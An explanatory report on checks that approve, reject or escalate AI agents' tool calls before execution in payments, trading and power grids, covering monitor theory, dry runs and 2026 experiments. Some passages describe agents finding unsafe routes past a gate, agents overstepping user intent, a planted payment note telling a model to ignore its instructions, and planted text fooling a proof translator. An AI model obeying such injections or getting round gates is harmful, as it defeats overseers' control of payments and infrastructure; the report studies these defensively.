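# Checking AI Agents' Actions Before They Run in Finance and Critical Infrastructure

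## What is checked before an agent's action runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act on other systems. In finance and critical infrastructure, some of the text the model produces becomes commands to make payments, place brokerage orders or operate switches on a power grid. A pre-execution check is a test that separate software applies to such a command before it takes effect. Banks and grid operators applied similar tests to commands from human staff and ordinary programs long before language models existed. The difficult case with agents is a command that has the correct form and comes from an agent with permission to send it, but is still wrong.

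### From text to a tool call

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the usual loop. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and their types. The model may return a tool call instead of an ordinary answer. The call contains the name of a tool and a value for each argument. The application then runs its own code with those values and sends the result back to the model, which writes an answer or produces another call.

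So the model executes nothing. *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, an Aalto University course page, says the application inspects and validates the request before running the function. A gate is software outside the agent that approves, rejects or escalates the call at this point. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users attach a script that, according to Anthropic's documentation, runs after the model has created the arguments and before the program processes the call. Later gates can check the call again. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, requires the server that offers a tool to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, regardless of what the agent's owner has already checked.

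### One payment and four checks

Take an invented company whose agent has to pay Harlow Print an invoice for $1,250.00. The payment tool takes whole cents, so the right value is 125,000. The agent multiplies by a hundred twice and emits this:

```
{"tool": "pay_supplier",
 "arguments": {"supplier_id": "S-2041",
               "invoice_id": "INV-7730",
               "amount_cents": 12500000}}
```

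That is $125,000.

The structural check tests whether the call names a known tool and includes all required fields, with the right types and values within allowed ranges. It needs only the call and the schema. The call with the wrong amount, 12,500,000, passes because the amount field takes a whole number. OpenAI's strict mode is useful because it reliably makes the model's output fit the schema, but it doesn't catch this error, since the wrong amount fits the schema too. Setting a maximum in the schema also helps little, because it has to allow the company's largest payment.

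The permission check comes next. It uses the agent's identity and a written policy to test whether this agent may make this kind of call. *KAIJU* (2026), a design for such a gate, has a list of allowed tools and refuses everything else by default. It also sets a ceiling on how much impact a task may have. Whoever starts the task chooses that ceiling, and the language model cannot change it. The policy in the example allows payments to approved suppliers up to $200,000. Harlow Print is an approved supplier and $125,000 is under the limit, so the call passes this check too. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss from one call, but the check still wouldn't compare the payment with what the company owes. A $100,000 limit would stop this payment, but the same slip on a $500 invoice would still send $50,000.

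The argument check compares the values in the call with the task, the records and the tool's preconditions. The gate looks up invoice INV-7730, finds that 125,000 cents are due, not the 12,500,000 in the call, and rejects the call. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a working check of this kind. Before each call that changes data, ordinary code compares the arguments with the results of earlier tool calls and returns any violation those results establish. A second language model then judges the call against the policy and the conversation. The gate also checks whether anyone requested the action, and flags the call if the judging model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or lower.

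The last check, the consequence check, predicts the state of the target system after the action and tests whether that state is in the safe set, meaning the states that the written limits allow. It needs more information than the other checks: the current state, a way to compute what the action would change, and the limits themselves. Suppose the company's account holds $400,000 and its treasurer requires at least $100,000 to stay there. The wrong payment, a hundred times the debt, would leave $275,000, so the consequence check would pass it. On a power grid, the consequence check often catches errors that a comparison with the request would miss. A command to open a breaker can match the operator's request exactly and still overload the neighbouring line, and only a check that predicts the power flows would block it.

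The same payment could instead have the right amount, 125,000 cents, but the wrong payee, S-2014 (Harlow Printing), which is another approved supplier. The form is correct, the amount is far below the limit, and the balance falls by the expected $1,250. A gate that compares only the amount with the invoice approves this call. To catch the error, the gate must also compare the payee's identifier or bank account, since a loose match on names would probably accept "Harlow Printing" for "Harlow Print".

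Both calls are valid but wrong actions, because they pass the structural check but defeat the purpose of the person or firm the agent acts for. The argument check can catch both, but only if somebody thought to compare the fields that are wrong. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Madhulika Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the non-profit Partnership on AI, makes the general objection that "constraints alone assume you can predict failures" and concludes that firms also need monitoring while agents run. That seems right, though this payment has a simpler remedy. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. If the tool took only an invoice number, and code fetched the amount and the payee from the record, neither error could occur, although the agent could still pick the wrong invoice.

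### Four kinds of dry run

A consequence check requires a prediction of the action's effects. This prediction usually comes from a dry run, which is a trial of the action that doesn't make those effects real. Engineers use "dry run" or similar terms for four quite different procedures.

In a tool's own validate-only mode, the target system processes the request but stops before saving anything. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many servers, has such a mode. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server fills in default values, applies its validation rules, lets its plug-ins alter or refuse the request, and returns the object as it would have stored it. An older dry run worked only on the user's machine, so it missed every rule held on the server. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, the documentation of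 a system that runs on top of Kubernetes, describes the same procedure today. The user learns whether the server would accept the request and what it would store, but not whether the new software would work. A payment system with such a mode would return "accepted: $125,000.00 to Harlow Print", which helps only if someone compares it with the invoice.

A digital twin is a computer model of the real system, loaded with the system's estimated current state. A grid operator's twin, for example, calculates how much power would flow on every line if a given breaker opened. A twin can predict physical effects that no validation rule covers, but its predictions are only as accurate as the model and the state estimate.

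A forked copy starts from the live state and runs the real code. This suits blockchains, where the state is public and anyone can run the same programs. The result is exact for the moment of copying, but the live state may change before the real action runs, which is called state drift.

With a small real trial step, the firm first carries out the action at a scale where it can tolerate a failure. For example, it sends one cent to a new supplier and waits for the supplier to confirm, or updates one server before the other thousand. This is the only one of the four procedures that tests the real system, and it has real effects, so it is not strictly a dry run. SiliconANGLE's *Well behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) notes that reliability engineers already rely on staged rollouts and on limits to how much one change can affect, and warns that agents' speed leaves less time to react. Some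 actions cannot be usefully tested this way. A breaker is either open or closed, and a small share order reveals little about how a large one would move the price.

### Verdicts, and what happens when the gate breaks

A gate can approve an action, reject it or escalate it to a person. Many designs start with tests that need little compute. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a rule engine gives each call a risk score between 0 and 1 (deleting a database scores 0.95). It approves calls that score below a low threshold, blocks those at or above a high one, and passes the rest to a second language model, which reads the call's arguments and the agent's recent reasoning.

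When a check rejects an action, the agent usually receives the reason and tries again, sometimes with a worse approach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports one experiment in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents had found other unsafe ways past the gate. This result comes from a single study, which is too little evidence to rely on the exact figures.

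Escalation is weakened when people stop reading the requests they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Still, a clerk who has approved two hundred correct invoices cannot be relied on to notice extra zeros on the next one.

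A gate can also crash or return something unreadable. It fails closed if the action does not run without a clear approval, and fails open if the action runs anyway. Command Code's *Hooks Reference*, the manual of another programming agent, documents a gate that fails open: if the script's output does not parse, the program logs a warning and the tool proceeds. A typing error in the script can therefore switch the check off. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for its dry run, describes a check that fails closed. If a plug-in has not declared that it handles dry runs correctly, the server rejects every dry-run request that would involve it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a script that returns no decision neither approves nor blocks the call, which continues to the normal permission procedure. For payments, failing closed is the clear choice, because a late payment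 usually costs less than a wrong one. The choice is less clear on a grid, where blocking an urgent command to disconnect load can itself cause damage.

### Why the check has to come first

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (Partnership on AI, September 2025) bases how much checking an action needs on its stakes, its reversibility and the agent's affordances. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be, and they are high when the agent has access to financial data or controls critical systems. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. The report lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as remember across sessions or choose and combine tools freely. The report recommends stronger controls when stakes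 are high, outcomes are irreversible or affordances are wide. Because no single control catches every failure, it recommends applying controls before actions, during them and across steps.

A check after the action also needs something to trigger it. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, separates loud failures from silent ones. A command with a misspelled option fails loudly, returning an error that the agent can read and correct. An edit to "lines 40–52" of a file that has shifted by one line fails silently, because it overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. The $125,000 payment is also a silent failure, since the bank replies "completed". Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, gives money sent to the wrong account as an example of damage and says that hours or days may pass before anyone notices. By then, the company has to ask the recipient to return the money.

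Some designs apply stricter checks to actions that are riskier or harder to undo. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a design that sends every irreversible call to a person unless prior verification has covered it. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) likewise reserves extra verification or human confirmation for high-risk steps such as payments, and lets read-only queries run with little scrutiny.

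### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

The unsafe approval rate is the share of truly unsafe actions that a gate lets through. The false rejection rate is the share of truly safe actions that it blocks. Althoubi's test of a checker for typed computer commands provides real counts, with invalid commands standing in for unsafe ones:

| | Gate refused | Gate admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid commands | about 7,610 | about 334 | 7,944 |
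| Valid commands | 198 | 1,788 | 1,986 |

The gate approved 334 of 7,944 invalid commands, an unsafe approval rate of 4.2%, and rejected 198 of 1,986 valid ones, a false rejection rate of 10.0%. Each rate is calculated within one group, so neither depends on how common invalid commands are, but the burden on users does. Four in five commands in this test were invalid. If only 100 in 10,000 were, the same gate would catch about 96 of them and reject about 987 valid ones, or about ten false alarms for every invalid command caught.

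A gate that wrongly blocks fewer actions tends to miss more of the ones it should block, and vice versa. Anthropic tested its Claude Code gate on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. According to the blog gu-log (2026), which relays the figures, the first stage of the gate alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones, while the full gate wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The 17% represents nine of the 52 cases, so a standard 95% interval for the full gate's miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Accepting more misses in return for fewer wrong blocks may well be sensible for a programming tool, but it would need a separate argument for payments.

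Several kinds of evidence bear on how well such gates work. A mathematical proof can show that a gate never approves a call outside a stated rule, provided the assumptions about the system hold, but it can't show that the rule is right. In controlled experiments, researchers know which calls are wrong, so they can measure how often a gate approves wrong calls and blocks correct ones, but only for the errors they planted. In simulations of grids, wallets and markets, researchers can corrupt the data or change conditions after the check and see how a gate fails, but the size of the effect in a real system remains unknown. Reports from deployed systems and incidents involve real money and outages, but they rarely include the number of calls that went right, which is needed to calculate an error rate. Much of this evidence is weak. Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims about specifying,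 verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans, and gave seven of them the lowest rating for certainty.

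## What a pre-execution check can be proved to guarantee

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes the limits of monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way, and so does a gate that can only approve or reject an agent's actions.

Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Any run that breaks such a rule breaks it at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo the breach. "Never pay an unapproved supplier" is a safety property. "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, a rule that something good eventually happens. No halting monitor can enforce it, because halting the agent would only make payment less likely, and the monitor could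 never detect a breach, since the company might still pay an overdue invoice later.

A monitor can observe only the run so far. If that run breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might never take that step. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Returning an error and letting the program try something else, as most agent gates do, doesn't extend what a monitor can enforce beyond safety properties.

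In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a monitor can enforce the rule that a seller, once paid, does nothing except deliver. But the seller can satisfy that rule by doing nothing at all, and the monitor can't make it deliver. Adding a deadline doesn't solve this problem. "Pay within 30 days" is a safety property, since an unpaid invoice on day 31 is a definite breach, but a monitor still can't enforce it because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. Some rules fall outside the theory altogether. For example, whether an agent leaks a secret through the amounts it pays depends on what it would have paid had the secret been different, and a monitor observes only one run.

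### What a gate gains by holding actions back

*More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, describes a monitor called an edit automaton that can also suppress an action while the program keeps running, or insert an action the program never requested. In the paper's example, a customer at a market must take and pay for the same number of apples. If the customer takes the apples first, the automaton holds that action back. When a payment for the same number arrives, it releases both actions together. If the customer does something else instead, the automaton issues a warning and neither action takes effect. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to either let the apples go or end the run.

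Bauer and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on every legal action at once. They can enforce more if the monitor may delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed a monitor that reports each action to the program as successful but holds the actions back until the whole sequence is legal. This works for rules under which an endless run is legal exactly when it is legal at infinitely many points along the way, provided that doing nothing is legal and the monitor can compute whether any finite run is legal. These rules include every safety property and some others, such as "a session that does anything must eventually write an audit record".

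A monitor can pretend that an action has happened only if nobody outside needs to see it happen. Ligatti and colleagues give the counterexample of email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should not have sent it. The same problem arises with a bank transfer that returns a confirmation number from the recipient's bank, and with opening a breaker, which changes the meter readings that the agent will read next. Monitors are also limited in which actions they can insert. For example, a monitor can't sign a document for someone whose private key it lacks. A gate can still usefully hold draft payments until a batch is complete, but when the money is about to move, it can only approve or reject.

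Halting monitors are easier to combine than edit automata. Running several in sequence enforces all of their rules, so a firm can write a permission check and a balance check separately and run both. Running several edit automata in sequence can fail to enforce every rule, because one may insert an action that another forbids.

### Trusted checks around untrusted controllers

Control engineers faced a related problem when they wanted to use complicated controllers that nobody could fully verify. In 2001, Lui Sha published an answer, the simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as a way for a system to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) describe a design with a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller, and decision logic that switches between them. The Boeing 777 has such a pair of controllers,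 a sophisticated primary one and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

The decision logic only has to establish that the complicated controller's command leads to a state from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. It doesn't have to establish that the command is the best one, or even a correct one. The idea therefore carries over to language models, which nobody can verify either. Payment systems usually lack a simple controller, so their fallback is to do nothing and call a person.

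Shielding applies similar reasoning to programs that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a written rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. *Follow the STARs* (2025) likewise describes shields as separate from the existing controller, which they treat as a black box, so engineers can change the rule without retraining the controller.

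The main lesson of shielding for agent gates is that an action may be unsafe even if the next state is safe. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the water level in a 100-litre hot-water tank must stay below 100 litres. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 flow out. To limit wear, a valve that opens must stay open for three seconds. Suppose the level is 94 litres. One second after the valve opens, the level is at most 96, which is still safe. But the valve can't close yet, and after three seconds the level may reach 100. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening at any level above 93.

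To find that number, the method treats control as a game between the controller and an environment that makes the worst moves the model allows, such as maximum inflow and no outflow. It computes the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action exactly when it leads into that set. Even this one tank produces a game with 602 states.

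Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run with the shield breaks the rule, and that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far could cause a violation after it. Both proofs assume that the real environment fits the model. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow without contradicting either proof.

The same trap exists in payments. The company from the earlier example has $400,000 in its account and must keep at least $100,000 there. Its agent signs a contract that commits the company to paying $150,000 now and $200,000 next week, and neither instalment can be cancelled. The first payment leaves $250,000, so a check of only the next state allows it. Unless new money arrives, next week's instalment will leave $50,000, which is below the minimum.

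### The release rule

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, writes down a rule of this type for a language-model agent that proposes commands to a simulated power grid, and the rule suits payments equally well. Let *x* be the estimated current state of the system, *a* the proposed call, and *S* the safe set. The dry run computes predict(*x*, *a*), the state after the call. Then:

```
approve a   if and only if   a is well formed
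                             and predict(x, a) lies in S
```

The claim is that no approved action takes the real system out of *S*. It needs three assumptions:

- **Full coverage:** every action passes through the gate.
- **Faithful execution:** the system executes approved actions and no others.
- **Exact prediction:** for every quantity that *S* limits, the predicted value equals the real value after the action.

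To prove this, suppose one of the agent's actions reaches the real system. Full coverage means that the action went through the gate, and faithful execution means that the gate approved it. Under the release rule, its predicted next state lies in *S*. Exact prediction means that the real next state has the same values for everything that *S* limits, so the real next state also lies in *S*.

If the system starts in *S* and only the agent's actions change it, the same argument applies at each step, so the system always stays in *S*. Real systems also change without the agent acting, for example when demand for electricity rises or a direct debit falls due, and the proof doesn't cover those changes.

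Rafy states the proposition for the *modelled* next state. In that form, it follows almost by definition from the release rule, because the gate never approves a call whose predicted state lies outside *S*. The assumption that predictions are exact extends the result to the real grid, and it is by far the hardest of the assumptions to satisfy.

The proof also doesn't show that the gate is useful, since a gate that rejects every call satisfies the theorem. Schneider makes the general point that a stricter rule always enforces a weaker one, and that the strictest rule permits no runs. The theorem guarantees an unsafe approval rate of zero, with "unsafe" meaning outside *S*, but the false rejection rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

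### What breaks without each assumption

The guarantee assumes **full coverage**, meaning that the gate checks every action that could break the rule. Suppose a company's payment tool sits behind a gate, but the agent can also edit supplier records, and an overnight program pays whatever bank account is on record. If the agent changes Harlow Print's account number, the gate checks nothing because the agent made no payment, and the overnight program sends the money to the wrong account. Schneider describes the same problem with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule holds only if its author has listed every way to send a message, and some of those ways may be deep inside the system. Rafy's design addresses the problem by giving the agent no credentials for the control equipment. A gate that fails open loses full coverage whenever it crashes, because actions then go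 through unchecked. An agent that can edit the gate's script can also remove the checks, which is why Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to write to the monitor.

**Faithful execution.** The guarantee assumes that the system executes exactly what the gate approved. Suppose the gate approves a $1,250 payment to Harlow Print. The payment program sends it, but the bank's reply gets lost on the network, so the program tries again and Harlow Print receives $2,500. The gate checked the agent's request and decided correctly, but it never approved the second payment. The assumption also fails if other software rewrites the arguments after approval. A sensible remedy is to tie each approval to the exact call and make it valid only once.

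**Exact prediction.** The gate's data shows $400,000 in the account, and the agent proposes a payment of $150,000. The dry run predicts a balance of $250,000, above the $100,000 floor. But if $180,000 of payroll left the account that morning and the data is too old to show it, the real balance after the payment is $70,000. The result is the same if the data was right but the payroll leaves in the seconds between the check and the payment, which is called state drift. The arithmetic can also be wrong, for instance because the model leaves out an exchange rate. Rafy's guarantee for the grid excludes the corresponding faults, which are incorrect measurements, an outdated record of which lines are connected, and physical effects that the model omits.

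A weaker assumption is enough if the gate keeps a margin. Suppose the real balance is never more than *e* below the predicted one. If the gate approves a payment only when the predicted balance is at least $100,000 + *e*, the real balance can't fall below $100,000. The margin causes more false rejections. To allow for a payroll of $180,000, the gate has to require a predicted balance of $280,000, so it rejects the $150,000 payment even on days when no payroll is due. Somebody also has to know *e*, which may be feasible for a company account but is much harder for a grid with faulty sensors or an attacker.

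Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the limits somebody wrote into *S*. The mistaken $125,000 payment to Harlow Print stays within those limits, so approving it doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Limits on single actions do not bound a sequence

Suppose a company limits its agent to $1,000 per payment and intends it to spend at most $5,000 a day. If the agent makes ten $1,000 payments in one day, each is within the limit, but the total is $10,000, twice the intended budget. A gate that examines each payment in isolation can't catch this, even if it enforces the per-payment limit perfectly.

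Including the running total in the state fixes this. Let *t* be the amount the agent has spent today. A payment of *a* dollars changes the predicted total to *t* + *a*, and the safe set contains only states whose total is at most 5,000. The gate now approves the first five payments, which bring *t* to 5,000, and rejects the sixth, which would bring it to 6,000. A daily budget is a safety property in Schneider's sense because no later payment can undo overspending.

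Schneider notes that a monitor that sums all past values needs memory that grows without bound, though he doubts that this matters in practice. It doesn't matter for a daily budget, because the total resets to zero at midnight. But the reset lets an agent spend $10,000 in two minutes without breaking the rule, by making five payments at 23:59 and five more at 00:01. A budget over any 24 consecutive hours would prevent this, but the monitor would have to store the time of each payment.

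Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if the gate checks every request. Suppose they have spent $4,000 between them, and two of them each request another $1,000 at the same moment. If the gate handles both requests before it updates the total, it computes $5,000 twice and approves both, and the real total is $6,000. The exact-prediction assumption fails again here, because the state changed between one check and its payment. The gate can prevent this by approving a request and adding its amount to the total in one indivisible step, then subtracting the amount if the payment fails.

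### Preconditions that run

Such rules have to be in a form that a machine can test. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (Marron, 2026) proposes including them in the tool's description as preconditions, which are statements in a programming language that must be true before a call to the tool may run.

Marron starts from a bare payment interface that takes an amount, a payer and a payee. A structural check would accept any amount, even a negative one. The first improvement requires the amount to be above zero and at most $100. Marron then replaces the $100 cap with a limit set by the user and adds a list of the accounts that the call may touch. The last version also checks a log of earlier events. A payment above the limit may go ahead if the log shows that the user approved that amount for that payee. The agent can't forge the approval because only the system that runs the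 calls can write to the log, and it records what happened.

The worked example is a script for splitting a restaurant bill. It asks a language model to read a text message and return half of the bill, then transfers that amount. The model may misread the message, or a friend may have written a joke into the payment note telling the model to ignore its instructions and pay $1,000. If the amount is above the limit, the precondition is false and the transfer doesn't run. The tool Sundew analyses a script before it runs and searches for inputs that would violate a precondition. The user can then avoid running a script that would abort after some of its steps have taken effect. Sundew examines only inputs up to a certain size, on the assumption that most errors show up on small ones, so finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

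None of this ensures that the amount matches the user's share of the bill. If the meal cost $120 and the model answers $90 instead of $60, a user with a $100 limit still sends $90. Marron also concedes that the final version permits double payment, because the approval stays in the log after the first transfer and a second, identical transfer also passes the check. A stricter precondition could require the log to contain more approvals of that payment than earlier transfers of it. A precondition can also check the daily budget by adding up today's transfers in the log and comparing the sum with $5,000.

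Marron's figures are for a related tool that generates tests from these specifications and reaches 70–90% line coverage on standard benchmarks. They show that the specifications are useful to programmers, but they don't measure how many wrong payments the preconditions would stop.

### Orders as claims to be proved

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) goes further and proposes requiring a mathematical proof for every order a trading agent places. It uses Lean 4, a programming language that can also be used to state and prove theorems. A small program called the kernel checks each proof.

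The work begins before any trading, when a compliance officer writes a rule in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translates the sentence into Lean, and Lean compiles the result. If the compiler finds an error, Aristotle corrects its translation and tries again. The gateway then stores the rule as an axiom, a statement that later proofs may use without proving it. Simplified, it might read:

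```
permitted(order)   if   value(order) <= 0.10 * capital
```

Later the agent calls a trading tool to buy 50,000 Apple shares at the market price. A gateway program between the agent and the exchange intercepts the call and looks up the current share price and the firm's capital. Suppose the share price is $200 and the capital is $120 million. The claim is then that the order's value of $10 million is at most 10% of the capital, which is $12 million. The kernel verifies the proof and the order goes out. If the capital were $90 million, the limit would be $9 million. No proof of the claim would exist, so the gateway would block the order and record which rule failed.

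Rashie claims that this design "directly" satisfies the US market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges, as well as the requirements of three other US oversight bodies. Rashie also claims that a firm that adopted it fully would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

The proof covers the rule as Aristotle translated it, which may not be the rule the officer meant. In the 10% rule, "available daily capital" might mean the figure at the start of the day, so ten trades of 10% each could commit all of the firm's capital. It might instead mean what remains after each trade, in which case ten trades at the limit commit about 65%, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35. Or the officer may have meant that the whole day's trading should stay under 10%, which would make both translations badly wrong. All three versions compile,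 because Lean can check that a translation is valid Lean but not that it matches what the officer meant.

Rashie concedes much of this, stating that Aristotle's output is correct relative to the formalised statement. Rashie also describes an attack in which planted text causes Aristotle to map a forbidden action to a permitted symbol, after which the kernel approves the violation. The proposed defence is a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol. That should help against synonyms and planted text, but somebody still has to decide what "capital" stands for. Rashie also proposes running everything inside a sandbox, an environment from which code can't reach other systems. A sandbox would contain a malicious program, but it wouldn't stop a wrongly approved order, because approved orders are allowed out.

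There are smaller problems too. The example order is a market order, which has no fixed price until it executes, so the kernel's proof relies on the last quoted price, which may differ from the price the firm pays. Storing rules as axioms is also risky, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. If two translated rules contradict each other, every claim follows from them, including the claim that any given order is permitted. Successful compilation doesn't rule out such a contradiction. Finally, the market access rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk. A kernel can't prove that 10% is a reasonable limit for a particular firm, because that is a judgement for the firm's officers and its regulator.

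The paper reports no measurements of its own. Its headline speed of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon Web Services' tests of Cedar, a language for access policies, in which the equivalent Rust code took 7 microseconds. Those tests evaluated access requests against a model written in Lean, which is a different task from checking a proof about a trade. How often Aristotle mistranslates a rule matters more than the speed, but Rashie leaves measuring this to the first phase of a future roll-out. In that phase, the system would check an agent's actions after they had run, and staff would compare its results with the decisions of human compliance reviewers.

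For a rule as simple as the 10% limit, a proof adds little, since one line of ordinary code makes the same comparison. Proofs are more useful when they cover every possible request at once. Rashie's best example is again Cedar, where Amazon's engineers proved that a policy forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it, whatever order the software evaluates them in. Testing individual requests could not establish that. Engineers could prove a similar theorem for a payment gate, for example that no sequence of approved calls ever exceeds the daily budget. Proving it once would do more for the company than a separate proof for each payment.

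## Tests of structural checks and argument checks

A firm with a proof about its gate's rules still needs to know how many wrong calls the gate will approve in practice. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this for the structural check and the argument check, the two layers that take the fewest resources to run. Nearly all used simulated tools, which put no real money or equipment at risk.

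### How much a structural check lets through

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, compared a structural check directly with stricter ones. In their design, the agent has to send a structured explanation with every tool call. The explanation names the tool, the operation, the resource it affects, the largest amount involved and the policy rule that allows the action. Software on the server treats all of this as unproven and compares it with its own records, including a record of what the user asked for. A contradiction leads to denial, and an uncertain or incomplete claim leads to human review. For amounts, the rule is:

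```
amount in the call  <=  amount claimed  <=  amount the user authorised
```

If the agent repeated the hundredfold invoice error in its explanation, the call would satisfy the left-hand inequality but fail the right-hand one.

The test covered four actions: creating a transaction, updating one, deleting one and exporting a limited number of records. Zhu and Wang wrote 17 cases for each action, or 68 in total. Everything matched in 4 cases, something was uncertain or incomplete in 16, and there was a hard mismatch in 48, such as the wrong tool, the wrong resource or a larger amount than the user requested. They ran every case under four versions of the check, which produced 272 results. The main measure is the share of the 48 hard-mismatch cases that the check forwarded to the next step, where the server saved a draft without executing anything.

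| Version of the check | Hard mismatches forwarded | Share of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Any explanation that isn't empty | 48 | 1.0000 |
| Strict schema validation | 44 | 0.9167 |
| Payload binding | 28 | 0.5833 |
| Full method | 0 | 0.0000 |

Schema validation checked only whether the explanation had the right form, and it stopped four cases. Payload binding also compared the explanation's tool, operation, resource and amounts with those in the call. It still forwarded more than half of the mismatches, partly because the agent writes both the explanation and the call. In some cases the two matched but both went beyond what the user had asked for, so only the server's own record could reveal the error. The full method forwarded no hard mismatches and still created drafts for the 20 other cases.

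Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the rules, so the zero shows that the software follows its specification, but not that it would catch errors nobody had listed. The 0.9167 also depends on their choice of cases, and it isn't an unsafe approval rate, because a person could still have rejected the drafts. Both researchers work at Accentrust, which maintains the interfaces the method builds on, and they have not released the code.

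Another test of the method used 12 attacks adapted from a banking benchmark. All four versions stopped every attack, because the banking tools counted as high-risk and every call to them went to human review by default. The full method changed the verdict from "review" to "deny", which would spare a reviewer 12 requests.

### What one wrong value does to a task

A missed error would matter less if the agent noticed a strange result and corrected its own mistake. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how often this happens with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools.

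To separate valid calls from correct ones, Gurram wrote a scoring program that uses no language model. It works out from the user's request which calls a correct agent would make, then tests four things:

- The agent called the right tools.
- The arguments that actually ran match the request.
- Any change, such as a new appointment, left the system in the right state.
- The values in the final answer agree with the output of the correct call.

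Most of the simulated tools always return the same output for the same arguments, so the program can recompute what the correct call would have returned. If a user asks for the temperature in London and the agent looks up Manchester, the call passes the schema check but fails the argument test. An answer that gives Manchester's temperature also fails the last test.

Gurram then planted errors of this kind. Software between the agent and the tool changed one value in the agent's first call to another that still fitted the schema, such as a different city, another patient's identifier or a date 180 days away. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on. Gurram compared each of these runs with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, making 1,085 pairs from seven models.

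The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% (22.0 percentage points, 95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). This average understates the effect because some models rarely made a working call that the software could alter. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents had solved 277 of those tasks without the planted error, but they got 186 of those 277 wrong with it.

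In 286 pairs, a correct result became wrong after the change. In more than half of these (157), the agent never repeated the call with the right value, and in 135 of those 157, the final answer also contained unsupported values. The wrong call had returned a normal result for the wrong city or patient, with no error message to prompt the agent to check it.

These figures describe the effect on the final answer, not on each step. Earlier versions of the paper divided the process into stages and reported a propagation probability of about 0.62, but Gurram withdrew that figure after finding that the scoring code did not measure propagation.

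The experiment also shows the effect of a wrong value, but not how often agents choose one. In the unaltered runs, each model's pass rate for arguments was at most about four points below its pass rate for tools. This suggests that the agents rarely chose wrong values on their own, at least in simple tasks where the request usually stated the value. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at noticing a strange result.

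Structural signals gave no warning of the planted errors. Gurram tested a monitor that stops the agent at its second validation or tool error. The monitor fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a planted wrong value and on 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

A fuller version of the monitor also withheld answers containing numbers that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers and lowered the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%, but withholding the same number at random would have lowered it to 37.1%. Under the stricter scoring program, the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the unmonitored agent had got 100 of those wrong, while a random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Any gate that blocks a third of all actions will stop many bad ones, so its developers should compare it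 with random blocking at the same rate.

### Actions that agents only described

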